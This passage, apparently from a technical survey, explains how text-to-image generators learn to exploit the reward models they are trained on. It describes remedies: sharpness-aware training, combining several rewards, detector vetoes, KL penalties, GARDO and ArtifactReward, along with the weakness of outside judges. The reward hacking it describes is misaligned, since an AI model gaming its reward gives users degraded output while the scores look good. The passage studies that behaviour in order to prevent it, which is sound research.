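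$$S=\mathbb E_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\Big],$$

the average drop in score that the most damaging small perturbation can cause. If a tiny change destroys a high score, the score probably rests on fragile features and not on what the picture shows.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and tracked the sharpness of the reward. As sharpness rose, PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This is only weak support for the comparison with adversarial attacks, because any two quantities that drift steadily during one training run will be correlated. Like HPS, PickScore is built on CLIP. Kim and Sim's remedy trains the generator on the lowest reward near each image instead of the image's own reward. It borrows the idea of adversarial training without retraining the reward model, and they report that it reduced reward hacking.

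### Using several rewards

An image that exploits one reward model may score badly with another, so training on several rewards is a natural remedy. For the larger Janus-Pro, training on HPS combined with Grounding DINO raised consistency on WISE from 0.434 to 0.478, while HPS alone lowered it. The images still looked oversaturated and contained artefacts.

Training on a weighted sum of scores often fails to improve all of them. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone, it rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while HPS fell by 2.8%. They then trained on four rewards with various weights and counted how often a new image beat the original model's on all four. This happened for 13.4% of prompts with the best mixture, slightly less than the 13.7% with the best single reward.

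Ba and colleagues' method sets a separate target for each prompt and uses a VLM to check for early signs of collapse. During training, it stopped using CLIP similarity and HPS but kept two newer preference scores. The share of images that won on all four rewards rose to 17.1%. Human raters preferred the method's images in 76% of comparisons with the original model's images and in 80% of comparisons with those of one weighted mixture.

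Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, also found that a preference score is unsafe to use as the only reward. The reward kept rising after image quality had begun to fall, both when they trained FLUX.2 [dev] on PickScore and when they used their own score, learned from about five million votes. They added checklists of what each prompt requires and detectors for known reward exploits, such as unrequested garbled text.

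The detectors act as vetoes. If $z$ is an image's preference reward relative to the others in its batch, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a trick and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0).$$

The veto caps a flagged image's reward at 0, so a reward of 1.2 becomes 0 and one of −0.5 stays the same. Avoiding the trick earns nothing extra, so the model can't raise its reward simply by passing the detector's check. The veto covers only tricks that the researchers have already noticed. In blind votes on the Arena leaderboard, the trained model scored 69 points higher than the original, enough to win about 60% of direct comparisons.

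### Limiting drift from the original model

Another remedy penalises the new model $\pi$ for moving away from the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' output distributions are. At the optimum, the probability of an image is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Suppose the original model was equally likely to draw two images, and the judge wrongly scores one of them 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the new model draws that image 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta=0.01$, it does so about 22,000 times as often.

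He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured the drawbacks of this protection. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check counts, positions and colours. They did not use HPSv3, a VLM-based preference score, in training.

| Model | GenEval | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Trained without a limit | 0.94 | 28.5 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
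| Trained with a constant limit | 0.81 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The constant penalty preserved quality but lost about 40% of the gain on GenEval for the same amount of training. GARDO penalizes only the roughly 10% of images that rank much higher on the main reward than on two other scorers. It also regularly updates the model it compares against. GARDO recovered the full gain, though its HPSv3 score stayed slightly below the original model's.

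How much a limit reduces the gain in score also depends on the task. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), training on PickScore raised the score from 22.34 to 23.41 without a limit and to 23.31 with one, so the limit reduced the gain by less than a tenth.

### A separate reward for artefacts

Hong and colleagues found that none of the rewards they tested reliably penalised structural faults, so they built one that does, called ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that an open VLM answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question automatically. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of their pairs, though this figure may be too high if those pairs overlap with the images used for tuning.

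The training results are stronger evidence, because GPT-4o graded them. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS corrected the fault it was built for, raising the larger Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.475 to 0.661, above the original model's 0.547. Consistency with the prompt rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the original model's score, and the aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582. ArtifactReward is also imperfect, and a model could learn to exploit its errors with enough training.

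### Judges that played no part in training

Checking whether any of these remedies worked requires a reliable measure, and a score is not necessarily reliable just because it was left out of training. In the GARDO experiment, CLIPScore rose slightly in the run without a limit, while HPSv3 fell by more than a quarter and the images became noisy and blurred. Someone who used only CLIPScore as an outside check would have missed this decline. GLIDE's evaluation, which used a second CLIP model, had the same weakness.

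VLM judges can also share a reward's errors. *GDRO* used UnifiedReward to look for reward hacking in a generator trained on GenEval. UnifiedReward grades prompt alignment, coherence and style. The alignment grade rose with the degree of hacking, so *GDRO* used only the coherence and style grades for this task.

Human votes aren't affected by errors that models share, but they depend on who votes. Ban and colleagues work partly for Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, and they trained their preference score on votes collected there. Their model's 69-point gain therefore shows that it suits Arena's visitors, but the gain might be smaller with other users.
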